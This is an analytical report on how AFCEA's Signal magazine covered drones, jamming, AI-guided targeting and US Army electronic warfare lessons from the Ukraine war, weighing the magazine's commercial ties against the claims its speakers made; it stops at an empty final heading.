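# Signal Magazine's Coverage of Drones, Electronic Warfare and AI in the Ukraine War

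## What Signal is and whose views it reports

Signal is the monthly magazine of AFCEA International, an American association for people who work on military communications, electronics, intelligence and information technology. AFCEA prints the title in capitals and calls the wider operation, which includes a website, newsletters, a podcast and webinars, "SIGNAL Media". (The messaging app is unrelated.) Since Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the magazine has reported the lessons that US and NATO officers, officials and defense companies draw from the war about cheap drones, software, artificial intelligence and electronic warfare, which is the use of radio energy to find, block or deceive an enemy's communications and sensors. These speakers often conclude that the war changes so quickly that Western forces must adopt such technology much faster and accept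 more risk in doing so. The credibility of that conclusion depends partly on who the speakers are and why they are speaking.

### The association and its magazine

AFCEA began in 1946 as the Armed Forces Communications Association. Its founders were military and industry leaders who wanted to maintain in peacetime the working relationships they had formed during the Second World War, according to SIGNAL Magazine's *Eighty Years of Connection, Innovation and Mission* (2026). The association added "Electronics" to its name in 1954. It now has more than 30,000 individual members and 1,700 corporate members in about 140 chapters around the world, according to its brochure *Empowering Innovation. Connecting Leaders. Advancing Global Security*. Its members include serving soldiers, civil servants, academics and companies that sell to the military. Its president, Bruce Crawford, is a retired US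 Army lieutenant general.

The association exists to bring buyers and sellers together. The brochure promises corporate members exposure to "key government buyers and decision-makers" and tells small firms that they can win business through the contacts they make. For tax purposes AFCEA is a business league, the same category as a chamber of commerce. ProPublica's *Armed Forces Communications And Electronics Association*, a compilation of its tax filings, puts revenue at $26.1 million in the year to September 2024, with 90.8% of it from "program services". Conferences probably bring in a large share of that, although the heading does not separate them from advertising or membership dues. Program revenue fell from $17.4 million in the year to September 2019 to $10.4 million in the year to September 2021, while COVID-19 disrupted AFCEA's conferences, and then doubled to $21.1 million in the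 year to September 2022.

Members receive Signal as part of their membership. Others can subscribe, and the digital edition cost $50 a year in 2025, according to AFCEA's *SIGNAL Media*. AFCEA's *2026 Media Planner* (2026), a price list for advertisers, puts average combined print and digital circulation at 33,500 in the 2025 fiscal year. Signal's readers, speakers and advertisers are largely the same people at different points in their careers. The planner reports that nearly two-thirds of readers take part in buying decisions, based on a 2020 survey of members and subscribers, and that 34% of industry readers have retired from the military or government and do similar work in the private sector.

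A small staff in Fairfax, Virginia, outside Washington, produces the magazine. AFCEA lists one vice president, Sandra Jontz, over both editorial and advertising on its staff page. Jontz was a reporter for more than two decades and covered wars for *Stars and Stripes*, an editorially independent daily newspaper about the US military. Nuray Taylor became editor in chief on October 1, 2026.

### From the conference stage to the page

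Much of Signal's coverage of the war originates at AFCEA conferences. TechNet Augusta, held each August in Georgia, covers the US Army's work on cyber operations and electronic warfare. The Intelligence and National Security Summit, near Washington, is a joint event with INSA, another association in the same field. In Europe, AFCEA holds TechNet Transatlantic in Frankfurt, and Signal has also covered TechNet International, a two-day conference and exhibition. Government and military visitors to AFCEA's events pay no registration fee. Companies exhibit at the events, and AFCEA's *Exhibiting Opportunities* says exhibitors at Augusta can meet "potential partners and clients".

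Typically, an official or executive gives a speech or sits on a panel, and a Signal reporter writes a short report on the remarks for the website. Signal then gathers the reports from each conference on one page. SIGNAL Magazine's *TechNet Augusta 2025 Coverage* (2025) lists eight, at least three of them about electronic warfare, and SIGNAL Magazine's *TechNet Augusta 2026 Coverage* (2026) lists six.

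*U.S. Army Modifies Its EW Approach To Counter Drones and More* (2025) is a good example of SIGNAL Magazine's coverage. It reports on an August 20, 2025, panel of five people, including the moderator, all of whom work for the Army. The reporter quotes four of them. The article also draws on an Army press release and adds a sentence or two of background, but it includes no Ukrainian soldiers, outside analysts or skeptics. The moderator, David May, an intelligence adviser at the Army's Cyber Center of Excellence, names drones and electronic warfare as the two major reasons for Ukraine's successful incursion into Russia's Kursk region in August 2024. The article is good evidence that a senior Army adviser holds this view, but it offers no second source for his explanation. According to a closing note, AFCEA organizes the conference with the Army center's help, and SIGNAL Media is AFCEA's official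 outlet.

Company employees appear with officials at these events and sometimes moderate the discussion. At the August 2026 summit, the first plenary session paired an adviser to the director of the Defense Intelligence Agency with a moderator from Broadcom, a technology supplier, according to INSA's program (2026). SIGNAL Magazine's *2026 Intelligence & National Security Summit Coverage* (2026) collects Signal's eight reports from the summit. One of them, SIGNAL Magazine's *Experts Call for New Approaches To Combat Global Drone Threat*, presents industry-government partnerships as part of the answer to drones. The European reports follow the same pattern. In SIGNAL Magazine's *Software-Defined Defense Is Necessary for Future Warfare*, the head of Germany's military cyber service tells a Frankfurt audience that countries that fail to digitize their forces will not survive on the battlefield.

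Signal also prints other kinds of article, including interviews and pieces by outside contributors. For these, according to the magazine's *SIGNAL Writers Guide*, the editors mainly want program managers, engineers and others who work on the technology, and they do not want copy from public affairs offices. This is a sensible way to get accurate technical detail, but it also means that the person describing a project often has a stake in its success.

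### Journalism and advertising

In its brochure, AFCEA describes Signal's commentary and policy coverage as "unbiased, informed journalism". SIGNAL Magazine's *About SIGNAL* promises "accurate, unbiased and ethical reporting" across the whole operation.

AFCEA sells companies several kinds of paid content, according to its *SIGNAL Media Planner*. For $6,825, a company can be the sole sponsor of the "Show Daily", a recap emailed to everyone registered for a conference. The company gets its logo and 120 words of "thought leadership" (the trade's name for articles that advertise a company's expertise instead of its products) in the email, and a daily piece of the same kind on the official event coverage website. For $16,500, a company can have a two-page feature in the magazine on a topic it chooses, written by a professional magazine writer who interviews the company's experts. Once AFCEA has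 accepted paid content, the advertiser has final approval over it. A company can also pay $6,825 for a 20-minute video in which a Signal journalist interviews its executives, with a summary article on Signal's website. According to the staff page, the director of digital news, who guides the online reporting, has hosted about a dozen 20-minute videos with technology executives.

Some barriers between Signal's editorial and advertising sides are visible. The 2026 conference pages put the staff's reports under the heading "Editorial Coverage". The writers' guide treats promotional articles as sponsored content and refers their writers to the advertising department. The advertising terms give sponsors control only over what they have bought. Some sponsorships are disclosed on the site, such as in the line crediting SAIC, a large defense contractor, above the cyber section in SIGNAL Magazine's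 *Guest Blogging*. AFCEA also promises to mark links in paid web articles as "sponsored", but most readers won't see the mark because it is in the page's code, where it is visible mainly to search engines.

None of this is evidence that a sponsor shaped any report on drones or Ukraine. Trade magazines commonly get their income from the industry they cover, and many do honest work. The more important limit is that a reporter who writes up a panel passes on what the panel said, and the people on AFCEA's panels tend to run military programs or hope to supply them. Many therefore have a professional reason to want more money spent on such technology, and spent sooner. They may still be right, and they often know things that outsiders do not.

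Signal is a good record of what this community believes and says about the war, but much weaker evidence that those beliefs are true. A report's value as evidence depends on the claim. When an Army officer announces that the Army will create new electronic warfare units, the report is strong evidence of the plan, because the officer speaks for the institution that made it. When the same officer explains why a Ukrainian attack succeeded, the explanation is usually second-hand. A supplier's view of what soldiers need deserves even more caution, since it may well match what the supplier sells.

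The public record is also incomplete, because only association members and subscribers can open the current digital issue or the archive of issues from October 2012 to October 2025, according to SIGNAL Magazine's *Digital Editions*. Readers can use the openly available articles, most of them conference reports from the website, to see which arguments appeared and who made them, but not to determine how often Signal made a point or to rule out that it also printed the opposing one.

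### The drones and the radio war

Russia invaded Ukraine from several directions on February 24, 2022, eight years after it seized Crimea and backed an armed revolt in the country's east. Its forces failed to take Kyiv, and the war became a long fight along a front of roughly a thousand kilometers, in which drones became central for both sides.

The word "drone" covers very different machines. The simplest is the commercial drone, usually a small four-rotor aircraft with a camera, which soldiers use to watch the enemy, correct artillery fire and drop grenades. A first-person-view (FPV) drone is also small and often costs only a few hundred dollars, but its pilot wears goggles that show the view from its nose and generally flies it into a target, destroying the drone. Larger fixed-wing aircraft scout well behind the front. Long-range attack drones, such as the Iranian-designed Shahed that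 Russia launches at Ukrainian cities, fly hundreds of kilometers to coordinates entered before takeoff. Ukraine has also used uncrewed boats against the Russian fleet.

Because this equipment is cheap, small units can modify it themselves and replace it when it fails. An American who served with the US military group assisting Ukraine writes in Small Wars Journal that cheap, adaptable systems have shifted responsibility for electronic warfare, air defense and firepower to lower levels of command, while US Army formations remain comparatively centralized.

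Most small drones depend on two radio links, one carrying the pilot's commands to the aircraft and one carrying video back. Many also use satellite navigation, such as GPS, to hold position or follow a route. Jamming can disrupt any of these by transmitting noise on the same frequency until the receiver can no longer pick out the signal. Satellite navigation is especially easy to jam because its signals come from some 20,000 kilometers away and are very faint when they reach the ground. Spoofing is a subtler attack that feeds the receiver false navigation signals so that it miscalculates its position.

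A jammer near the target has an advantage over a distant pilot because the strength of a radio signal in open air falls with the square of the distance it travels. If a drone is ten kilometers from its pilot and one kilometer from a jammer of equal power on the same frequency, the jammer's signal reaches the drone a hundred times stronger than the pilot's. The command link is therefore likely to fail close to the target, where the pilot needs it most. Hills and buildings add to the problem, since a drone that dives low may lose its direct line to the pilot even without jamming.

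Drone operators respond by changing frequency, and defenders have to find the new one. Software-defined radios make the change quick because software, rather than fixed circuits, sets their frequency and type of signal. Richard Godfrey, a senior Army warrant officer on the 2025 Augusta panel, said drones are very difficult to counter because they do not all use the same frequencies, or even the same kind of signal. Defenders need to keep updating their equipment's software and its library of known signals. Some drones do without a radio link and instead trail a hair-thin fiber-optic cable that carries commands and video, but the cable adds weight and can snag.

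Transmitting is dangerous because a radio signal gives away the sender's position. DefenseScoop (2026) reported from Augusta that US Army officers who had recently finished tours supporting Ukraine described a battlefield where an enemy can detect and target virtually every emission within minutes.

Software on the drone offers another way around jamming, but the word "autonomous" causes a lot of confusion here. Under remote control, a person steers throughout, and the attack usually fails if the link does. With last-stage guidance, the pilot flies the drone to the area and marks a target on the screen. Software then follows the marked shape in the camera image and steers toward it, even if the link is lost. A fully autonomous weapon would search an area, identify a target and attack it without anyone choosing that particular vehicle or person. A Shahed on a preset course may cross half of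 Ukraine with nobody steering it, but it is not fully autonomous because a person chose where it would come down.

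## 2022 to 2024: commercial drones, jamming and software written near the front

Ukrainian developers turned to guidance for the last stage of a drone's flight because jamming was eroding much of the advantage that cheap drones had given their army early in the war. Signal covered this change in articles between 2022 and 2024, mostly by reporting what American and European speakers said at AFCEA conferences.

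### How jamming led to last-stage guidance

Commercial drones first mattered because they let small units scout and direct artillery without asking a higher headquarters for an aircraft. Soldiers soon also armed the drones. Chávez's *Learning on the Fly* (2023) includes a photograph of a Ukrainian soldier loading a bomb onto a drone in Bakhmut in September 2022.

Manufacturers had designed commercial drones for hobbyists and film crews, who have no reason to expect jamming. Many use just two frequency bands, around 2.4 and 5.8 gigahertz, so a defender knows which frequencies to jam. Once a jammer overrides the control signal, the drone crashes or hovers until its battery runs out, according to Electronics360, an engineering news site. Some drones try to fly home instead, but they usually need satellite navigation, which jammers also target. Breaking Defense (2024) described an operator in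 Ukraine who lost his video link and then all contact with his drone, in an area where GPS rarely worked. He could only wait, and was lucky that it came back around midnight.

The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defense think tank, estimated in 2023 that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month. Jamming caused only some of these losses, since drones also crash, break down and are shot down. Ukraine could sustain them only because most of the drones were cheap.

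The radio link is even more critical for first-person-view drones because, unlike reconnaissance drones, they must fly close to the target and any jammer beside it. Front-line users talked mainly about first-person-view drones at a Warsaw conference run by the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit and Brave1, a Ukrainian government body that supports defense startups. The drones' pilots can operate only within a small radius, according to *The Future of Drones in Ukraine*, a conference report from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University.

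Last-stage guidance could let drones avoid the contest over radio frequencies during the final part of their flight. Brave1's head, Nataliia Kushnerska, told journalists that AI-enabled systems were a pressing priority for Ukraine, Savage reported in *Ukraine conflict* for the defense publisher Janes. By July 2024 a handful of Ukrainian startups were developing AI to fly drones, hoping to overcome Russian jamming and let drones work in larger groups, according to a Reuters story published by TechCentral as *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones in war with Russia* (2024).

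A Ukrainian estimate from 2024 put the hit rate of FPV drones flown by hand at 30 to 50%, and projected about 80% for drones with AI guidance. At those rates, 100 hits would take on average 200 to 333 drones flown by hand, or about 125 with AI guidance. Guided drones would therefore be cheaper per hit as long as each cost less than 1.6 times as much as a drone flown by hand with a 50% hit rate, or 2.7 times as much as one with a 30% hit rate. Destroying a tank would take more drones in every case, because a hit does not always destroy the target.

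The 80% figure was a forecast, and nobody had measured it across the front. Some accounts have since reported it as fact. Kirichenko (2025), published by the US Army War College, presents the rise from 30–50% to around 80% as something AI has already achieved. The figures match the forecast's, which suggests they were repeated rather than newly measured. In June of that year, the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) concluded that AI had not yet revolutionized the battlefield.

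There were technical reasons to doubt a quick shift to AI-guided drones. Guidance software can't help a drone that loses its link before the pilot has marked a target. The software also has to recognize or follow vehicles through smoke, mud and camouflage. Martynov, a Ukrainian developer quoted by the Washington think tank CEPA, predicted that AI-driven drones would make electronic warfare "helpless in the future". He also described the main obstacle, the huge amount of battlefield data developers need to train their models.

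### 2022: networks, satellites and radios

At TechNet Augusta on August 16, 2022, Lt. Gen. Maria Gervais said that events in Ukraine almost certainly represented the threats a US military network would face. Gervais was deputy commander of the Army's Training and Doctrine Command, which trains soldiers and writes the Army's guidance on how to fight. The detailed accounts of her speech come from the news outlets C4ISRNET and DefenseScoop, the latter in *Army lesson from Ukraine war*, not from Signal.

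Gervais was arguing for the "unified network", a plan to join the communications that Army units use in the field with those at home. But she said that neither electronic warfare nor cyberattacks are dominant on their own, and that they work best combined with other weapons. A force that can find an enemy by his radio signals is most dangerous when it also has long-range weapons to hit him. Russia showed this in 2014, when it located Ukrainian units from their transmissions and fired missiles at them. Gervais said that in 2022 Russian electronic warfare brigades again found Ukrainian artillery through its radios, and that they jammed drones and GPS. Russian cyberattacks had been only a nuisance because Russia had not managed to combine them with its other operations.

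Two outside analysts broadly supported her. Gavin Wilde of the Carnegie Endowment, a former National Security Council official, said that Russian jamming and hacking had not produced significant gains on their own, though jamming had begun to add to Russia's large advantage in artillery. Samuel Bendett of the Center for a New American Security told C4ISRNET that Russian electronic warfare had become better organized since February but could not cover the whole front. Russia probably concentrated it around valuable sites, which left gaps for Ukrainian drones.

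Gervais also wanted American forces to act on information faster. Ukrainian civilians were watching Russian troops with smartphones and personal drones, and soldiers used their reports for targeting. In the US system, she said, such reports would have to go back to the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes imagery and maps, to be compared with other data before anyone could fire. Her complaint is fair, but the delay comes from procedure, so buying more drones would not remove it. The check is also useful because a civilian's report can be mistaken, hours old or planted by the enemy.

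Signal's own report from the conference was headlined "Russia's War Demonstrates Need for Protected Army Network", and its subtitle attributes to "leaders" the view that the unified network is central to the Army's chances against its adversaries, according to AFCEA's *TechNet Augusta 22 Coverage* (2022). The Army had released its plan for the network in October 2021, four months before the invasion, and its generals then concluded that the war validated the plan. They may have been right, but institutions often find support for existing programs when they look for it in a new war.

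AFCEA's *U.S. GEOINT Is Clear Driver in Ukrainian Defense* (2022) reports that officials on a panel at that year's Intelligence and National Security Summit said they thought American commercial satellite imagery had reached Ukrainian fighters remarkably fast. ("GEOINT" is short for geospatial intelligence, information drawn from images and maps.) The panel credited companies that quickly adapted their services and a government that used several kinds of contract to buy them. Gervais had described a slow American system a few weeks earlier, but both accounts can be true, because buying images for an ally is much simpler than getting approval to fire on what they show.

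Moskaliuk and Malatest, both from the radio business, wrote Signal's most detailed early article on jamming, *Russia Versus Ukraine and the Role of Software-Defined Radios*. They reported that Russian forces had grounded Ukrainian drones by jamming or spoofing GPS and other signals, which left Ukrainian troops without a view from the air. One Russian jammer, the truck-mounted Zhitel, can reportedly shut down satellite navigation and mobile phones within 25 kilometers. The article is undated but mentions the partial mobilization that Vladimir Putin announced in September 2022.

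Brandon Malatest and Tamara Moskaliuk also explained how Ukraine fought back against Russian jamming. Powerful jammers are large and give off strong signals, so Ukrainian troops could detect them with American equipment and attack them with artillery, rockets and drones. Russian jammers often interfered with Russia's own radios too. Malatest and Moskaliuk concluded that software-defined radios are critical to this kind of war and that Ukraine needed a constant flow of supplies. Malatest is chief operating officer of Per Vices, which makes software-defined radios, and Moskaliuk is its former marketing director. Signal disclosed both affiliations and noted that the opinions were not AFCEA's. Much of the article's battlefield evidence is second-hand, from technology websites and the defense press.

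Their opening claim, that electronic warfare played a huge part in Russia's advances, looks too strong beside later research. In *Electronic Warfare in Ukraine*, McCrory (2023) agrees that Russia had invested heavily in electronic warfare since its 2008 military reforms, but finds that it had not taken full advantage of that investment during the invasion. McCrory works at King's College London and wrote for a NATO-affiliated center on air power.

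### 2023: preparing soldiers for jamming

A year after Gervais's speech, the Army's cyber school was planning to let every soldier experience jamming at their home base. Maj. Gen. Paul Stanton, who commanded the Army's Cyber Center of Excellence, told reporters at TechNet Augusta in August 2023 that infantry and armor students were already training under jamming in a pilot project, and that other branches would follow. Signal covered the session in *Army Expanding Electronic Warfare Training for Every Soldier*.

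Todd Boudreau, the cyber school's deputy commandant, said the change came from the Army's own exercises and from "observations in the world right now", without naming Ukraine. He reasoned that an enemy jamming a unit has already identified, located and targeted it, and could have chosen to destroy it instead. This is a sensible rule for training, since a jammed unit that stays put takes a serious risk, but it isn't always true, because jamming can also affect people nobody has targeted. Gervais had described Russian jamming as so indiscriminate that its effects reached Finland, where an airline canceled flights.

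Stanton said a base needs permission to use the frequencies, including at altitude, before it can switch on a jammer. The Army could jam large parts of the spectrum at Fort Irwin in California, where units go for their final exercises, but Stanton wanted soldiers to experience jamming before they got there. At Fort Gordon in Georgia, electronic warfare students had been training on a two-acre lot with room for only two classes at a time, which could interfere with each other's signals. The Army had approved a site of about 600 acres to replace it and was close to approving enough airspace for drones.

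Gen. James Rainey, head of Army Futures Command, which plans the Army's modernization, was the final keynote speaker at the same conference and argued for urgency on different grounds. He compared the competition in AI and quantum computing to the space race and the nuclear arms race, according to AFCEA's *Gen. James Rainey*. His argument is about rivalry between great powers and depends little on the war in Ukraine.

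### 2024: writing code near the front

Signal's fullest treatment of software in the war is AFCEA's *Software-Defined Warfare*, subtitled "Code Writing From the Trenches". The article is undated, but it appears in AFCEA's *TechNet International 2024 Coverage* (2024), and that conference was held in Brussels in early June 2024, according to NATO's communications and information agency (NCIA, 2024).

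The main speaker was Enrique Oti, chief technology officer of Second Front Systems, an American company that helps software suppliers get their products approved for military use. He said Ukrainian soldiers were writing code at the front to solve immediate problems, such as calculating indirect fire and connecting applications. He argued that soldiers know what needs fixing, so armies should "let them do it themselves".

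Indirect fire is mortar or artillery fire at targets the crew cannot see. To aim, the crew must calculate the barrel's direction and angle from the positions of the gun and target, their difference in height, the wind and the type of shell. A fairly simple program on a tablet can do this in seconds. Connecting applications could mean writing a short script that sends a target's coordinates from the program showing drone video to the aiming program, so that nobody has to retype them. Neither job requires a software company. When the work is done near the front, the person who notices a fault can describe it to the programmer that day and see the next day whether the correction works.

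Oti said, however, that soldiers' programs need standards for security and scope and that specialists should write the complex applications. He also complained that some things do not need NATO's standards and that meeting them does not guarantee that a product will work. David Byrne, who heads the information superiority unit at the European Defence Agency, stressed instead that systems have to work together. The two positions are in tension because a program that one battalion writes for itself may be useless to the battalion next door. Such a program may also stop working when its author leaves, and a mistake in one that aims artillery can kill friendly troops.

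Oti's description is plausible, although the article names no unit or program and doesn't say how common the practice is. Accounts from the Warsaw conference are consistent with it. CSET found that fighters were responsible for a great deal of innovation, though it was often low-tech, poorly coordinated and far from perfect. CSET also cautioned that it was relaying attendees' stories.

Another speaker in Brussels, Stefan Hefter, a partner at the consulting firm KPMG, said that "killer robots" carried a low risk with a high impact, but that he saw a very high risk in using AI for intelligence work. He explained that developers train large language models on civilian information, and armies then apply them to military questions. His preliminary research had found hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as true. He warned that a commander who relied on one could lead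 an entire force into disaster. Signal gives no figures from this research, but his warning is a useful argument against adopting all military AI at the same speed.

The article also discusses purchasing. Francesca Tortorella, an innovation officer at NATO's Defence Innovation Accelerator for the North Atlantic (DIANA), said that entrepreneurs had avoided NATO and European militaries because selling to them was so difficult. In her view, this left soldiers with outdated equipment. NATO created DIANA to help startups whose products have both civilian and military uses. About 1,300 startups had applied a year earlier for $100,000 each in initial funding, and DIANA chose 44. Nine of those would go on to the next round and receive another $300,000.

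The 1,300 applications make Tortorella's point more precise, since they suggest that many founders were willing to work with NATO when they could start by applying for a modest grant. Getting an army to sign a contract later is harder, and DIANA's grants do not oblige any army to buy. The planned awards total $7.1 million, a very small sum for an alliance of 32 countries. DIANA expected to run ten challenges a year from 2025, and Signal returned to the program in December 2024 with an article on protecting small firms and other innovators, according to AFCEA's *TechNet Transatlantic 2024 Coverage* (2024).

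AI-assisted targeting was a topic at the TechNet Augusta conference in August 2024. AFCEA's *TechNet Augusta 2024 Coverage* (2024) lists a Signal article headlined "18th Airborne Corps' 'Tricky' AI Journey". MeriTalk (2024), a separate government technology outlet, reported on a keynote at the conference by Brig. Gen. John Cogbill, the corps' deputy commander. He described Scarlet Dragon, an exercise in which soldiers use AI to search wide-area surveillance data for targets and pass them on digitally. The corps began the exercise in 2020, two years before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, so the invasion cannot have been the original reason for it.

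Ukraine was by then using similar software in combat. Its Avengers platform analyzes video from drones and fixed cameras and detects 12,000 pieces of Russian equipment a week, according to NCIA's *Ukraine showcases battlefield technology at NATO Edge 24* (2024). A small team watching the video would find far fewer. The total probably includes many vehicles more than once, since the same tank can pass several cameras in a week, and a detection is only the first step toward an attack.

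## 2025 and 2026: the US Army turns the lessons into equipment and training

By August 2025, when TechNet Augusta met again, the US Army was issuing new jamming equipment, planning new units and changing its training. Officials justified many of these changes by pointing to Ukraine. Signal's reports from 2025 and 2026 contain more dates and quantities than its earlier coverage, which makes it easier to judge how fast the Army is moving.

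### Russia's head start

When Maj. Nelson Godbolt, a senior instructor at the Army Cyber School, began a project on the war's electronic warfare lessons, Army recruits learned nothing about the subject in basic training. In AFCEA's *U.S. Army Plays Catch-Up to Russian EW Operations*, Godbolt explains how the United States fell behind. Russia kept its electronic warfare units after the Soviet collapse, modernized their equipment in the 2000s and continued to hold exercises, while the US Army turned to the wars that followed the September 11 attacks. He described Russia's effort as a 30-year investment aimed at taking away American precision weapons and long-distance communications, because Russian planners thought this would give them a better chance of forcing a stalemate.

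Godbolt said that Russian battalion tactical groups at the front have about 300 pieces of electronic warfare equipment. Such a group had roughly 600 to 1,000 soldiers at the start of the invasion, so his figure works out to one device for every two or three soldiers. That is believable only if most of the devices are small, as his description suggests. Soldiers at the front carry handheld and backpack jammers, often alongside a comrade with a shotgun. Farther back, cheap jammers run constantly to disrupt the navigation and control links of attack drones. Russia also has much larger systems to use against radar and satellite navigation.

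Ukrainian troops adapted by switching off their phones, avoiding their military radios and communicating through satellites in low orbit. Godbolt warned that such satellites may not work as well in the next war. He argued that they helped because they were new, and that an enemy will invest in defeating any capability it knows about. If he is right, a solution that worked for Ukraine in 2022 may have lost much of its value by the time another army buys it.

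### What happened at Kursk

Ukraine's incursion into Russia's Kursk region in August 2024 is an example of novelty giving an advantage. David May, the Army intelligence adviser, credited its initial success to drones and electronic warfare. He told the Augusta audience he thought the attack surprised the Russians because they did not know that Ukrainian units had the latest software in their electronic warfare equipment and had changed the frequencies of their attack drones.

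The advantage did not last. Russian and North Korean troops retook the town of Sudzha in March 2025, and the following month Russia claimed to have recaptured the whole Kursk region, which Ukraine denied. SIGNAL Magazine mentions the Russian claim but not how the fighting turned. Ukraine's secrecy and Russia's thin defenses on that part of the border could also explain the early success. Kursk is reasonable evidence that changing frequency can help to open an attack, but it shows little about how to hold the ground afterward.

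### Six minutes to stop a drone

Richard Godfrey, a warrant officer on the same panel as May, said that identifying an unfamiliar drone and creating a countermeasure while the drone is still crossing the battlefield would take great speed. He said he did not know whether the Army could do it in the next ten years.

A drone flying at 100 kilometers per hour covers 10 kilometers in six minutes. In that time the defender would have to complete the four steps that *Army Reprogramming Analysis Team* (Fox, 2024) describes. Specialists identify the threat from intelligence and soldiers' reports, decide how to respond, write the software and distribute it to the troops. The team, an office of about 183 people in Maryland, does this for the whole Army. Its head, Eric Bowes, was another of the Augusta panelists.

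Fox does not say how long the four steps take, but a study of the US Air Force gives some idea. Vedula, Tingstad and colleagues (2023), in *Outsmarting Agile Adversaries in the Electromagnetic Spectrum*, describe updates to aircraft operating software as "months-long". The Air Force can also update the separate data files that its electronic warfare equipment relies on, without rewriting the operating software. Vedula and colleagues concluded that aircraft now need to adapt within seconds to minutes. A soldier's jammer probably needs less safety testing than an aircraft does, so the Army may be faster, but even a one-day update would take 240 times as long as the six-minute flight of Godfrey's drone.

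Godfrey was describing the hardest case, however. Most drones a unit meets each day resemble those it met the day before, and an update that comes too late for the first drone of a new type can still work against later ones. Suppose an enemy moves all its drones to new frequencies every 60 days. Jammers that take 30 days to update will be out of date half the time. If the update takes three days, they will be current 95% of the time, and if it takes more than 60 days, they will never be current. Real changes are less regular, but the example shows why the Army would gain a great deal from faster updates even if it never met Godfrey's standard.

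Army researchers can already move a validated jamming technique onto different equipment within hours, according to *Army researchers speed up delivery of electromagnetic warfare capabilities* (Lafontaine, 2025). The U.S. Army's *From AI to Advanced Manufacturing* reports that Bowes's team has also developed an AI tool that writes code to alter radio signals. These advances help with writing and transferring software, but someone still has to discover what the new drone is transmitting, approve the update and install it.

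AFCEA's *Countering Small Drones* reports that David Sonntag, who works in business development at the counter-drone company Walaris, complained at a Frankfurt conference in December 2025 that customers leave crucial updates uninstalled. He said they have to test and certify each update first, and some are so glad to have a working system that they don't want to change it. Sonntag has a commercial interest in faster approval, but his account of the delay is specific and plausible. The customers' caution is also reasonable, since a faulty update could disable a jammer or make it block friendly radios.

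Bowes told the Augusta audience that no single countermeasure would be enough and that the Army would probably need a mixture of jamming, projectiles and directed energy, such as lasers. Jorge Rivero of the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research organization that works for the US government, said at the August 2026 Intelligence and National Security Summit that both armies in Ukraine already defend themselves in layers. According to SIGNAL Magazine, he described teams that intercept incoming drones and, as the last line of defense, a soldier with a shotgun.

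### The Manpack, from lesson to product

The Army's Terrestrial Layer System–Brigade Combat Team Manpack is a portable set that soldiers can use to find and collect radio signals and carry out electronic attacks. In an interview for AFCEA's *U.S. Army Officials Recommend Changes to Manpack System Based on Lessons Learned*, Lt. Col. John Cross, the product manager, traced the Manpack to the war in Ukraine, which he called the origin of the Army's "renewed emphasis" on electronic warfare. He said the Army had wanted something it could field fast and learn from. The Army was already developing a vehicle-mounted Terrestrial Layer System before the 2022 invasion, so the war is a better explanation for the Army's hurry than for the original idea.

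The Army gave Mastodon Design a $99,991,845 contract to supply the Manpack, train soldiers and get it into service. Units had been using it for about a year when Cross spoke. The Army planned to equip one brigade a month in fiscal 2025 and two a month in fiscal 2026, for a total of 36 by the end of September 2026. This is quick for a military purchase, and Cross said the project had also let the Army try out new purchasing powers.

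After crews updated the software, soldiers found the device unfamiliar and were not ready to use it. Even an update that improves a device can set a unit back for a time if its soldiers learned on the previous version. Cross responded by teaching soldiers to download and configure the software themselves, which electronic warfare troops had not usually done. The Army also set up a website where they can report faults and suggest changes.

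Cross's top priority was to connect the Manpack to other systems, above all the Army's software for planning electronic warfare. He also wanted links to map applications that small units use and to the Maven Smart System, which processes imagery and video for commanders at higher headquarters. A Maven link could let a headquarters compare a soldier's detection of a transmitter with drone video of the same place. Cross said, though, that the request for this link came mainly from a commander.

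Cross called the program extremely successful, but he is a product manager, and the article quotes no soldier who has used the Manpack. The article's most persuasive evidence is the fault he admitted.

### Bigger units and jammed training ranges

At Augusta, May announced a larger expansion. The Army had decided to double the size of the electronic warfare platoon in its mobile brigades, which are lighter infantry formations. It also aimed to create 18 electronic warfare companies across the regular Army and the National Guard within five years. A group of three-star generals, which May called the "EW board of directors", would help oversee the strategy the Army had released in March 2025.

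Col. Leslie Gorman, who represents soldiers' needs as this equipment is developed, said the first companies would begin work in Army divisions around fiscal year 2028, more than five years after the full-scale invasion. Gorman wanted equipment that soldiers can move from one vehicle to another, because a dedicated vehicle covered in antennas looks "like a porcupine" and is easy to spot. Her office was also considering sensors for drones, since the Army expects to retire larger uncrewed aircraft such as the Gray Eagle.

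The Army is expanding before it has decided how to use these units. Godbolt said that platoons were only just receiving their equipment and the Army had not yet worked out where a platoon should be, what it should do or what the new companies should get. The risk may be sensible, because soldiers need the equipment to work out how to use it.

The Army has written a training guide that lets a platoon leader turn an ordinary range into one with a contested radio spectrum, where soldiers can practice limiting their transmissions. Bases need permission for real jamming, partly because it can disrupt civilian networks. The U.S. Army's *Emulating the invisible threat* describes a partial workaround, a small device that soldiers of the 4th Infantry Division used in an exercise called Ivy Mass. It plugs into the cable of a vehicle's communications system and imitates the effects of jamming without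 transmitting anything. Soldiers then have to work out whether they are facing a jammer or a broken cable.

### Risks that Ukraine has to take

In a speech at the 2025 Intelligence and National Security Summit, Maj. Gen. Keith Phillips, a former US defense attaché in Ukraine, grouped the war's lessons under "three D's": defense, data and the defense industrial base (the companies and factories that supply an army). As an example of defense, he said Ukraine had essentially no control of its airspace in 2022 but was now doing remarkably well against bombardments almost every night, with a great deal of American help. He also said that most of Ukraine's arms production had been farther east, but the country started moving it westward in 2014 and so still had access to its factories after the full-scale invasion.

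Phillips's remarks on data are the most relevant to how much risk Western forces should accept. He asked how Ukrainians use, exploit and protect their data and what the United States could learn from them. AFCEA's *Three D's Among Lessons Learned in Ukraine-Russia War* (2025) reports him saying that an observer might think Ukrainians take a lot of risk, but they "don't have the luxury" of doing otherwise because the threat is so pressing. This explains why a country under attack might use a barely tested program. A country at peace usually has time to test, so the same risk may not be worth taking there, even if Ukraine was right to accept it.

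### AI and faster purchasing

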